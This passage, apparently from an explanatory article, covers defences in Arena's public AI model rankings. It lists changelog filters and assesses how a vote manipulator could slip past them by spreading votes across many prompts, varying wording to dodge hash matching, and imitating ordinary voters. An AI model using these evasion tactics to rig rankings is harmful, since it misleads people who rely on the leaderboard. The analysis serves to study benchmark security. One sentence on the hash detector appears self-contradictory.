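| July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity |
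| September 2025 | Removal of votes by people with statistically unusual voting patterns |
| January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters, and removal of duplicate votes in the image and video arenas |
| March 2026 | Voting on videos limited to the person who wrote the prompt |
| May 2026 | Corrections for answer position and for the company whose model the user had been chatting with |

The limit on video votes removes an obvious way to game the results. Previously, several members of Arena's community on the chat platform Discord could vote on the same pair of videos, so a group that identified a model once could have cast many votes.

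Arena's filter for repeated prompts removes around 10% of all votes, but it is much weaker than the rule behind the $39,600 estimate. It limits the number of votes kept for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. Someone who spread 322 votes over 200 prepared prompts would use each prompt less than twice on average, so those prompts are unlikely to be among the most frequent.

The filter also compares hashes, short codes calculated from a text. Even a small change to a prompt normally produces a different hash, unless the site first removes such differences. The manipulator could therefore vary the wording slightly to avoid a match, and the detector would probably still work.

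Arena invites visitors in its FAQ (September 2026 copy) to submit as many prompts and votes as they like, so its rate limits presumably affect only very heavy use.

Researchers have used only recorded or simulated votes to test altered public rankings, the filter for unlikely votes, the new weights for copied models and You-Rank-We-Rank. Arena's changelog doesn't list any of these methods.

Arena's filter for unusual voters is the current protection most directly relevant to identified votes, but Arena hasn't said in the changelog how it works or how many votes it removes. Arena says the filter is meant to remove votes that are "arbitrary, rather than based on the quality of the responses". A manipulator who imitates ordinary voters in most battles might not look arbitrary.
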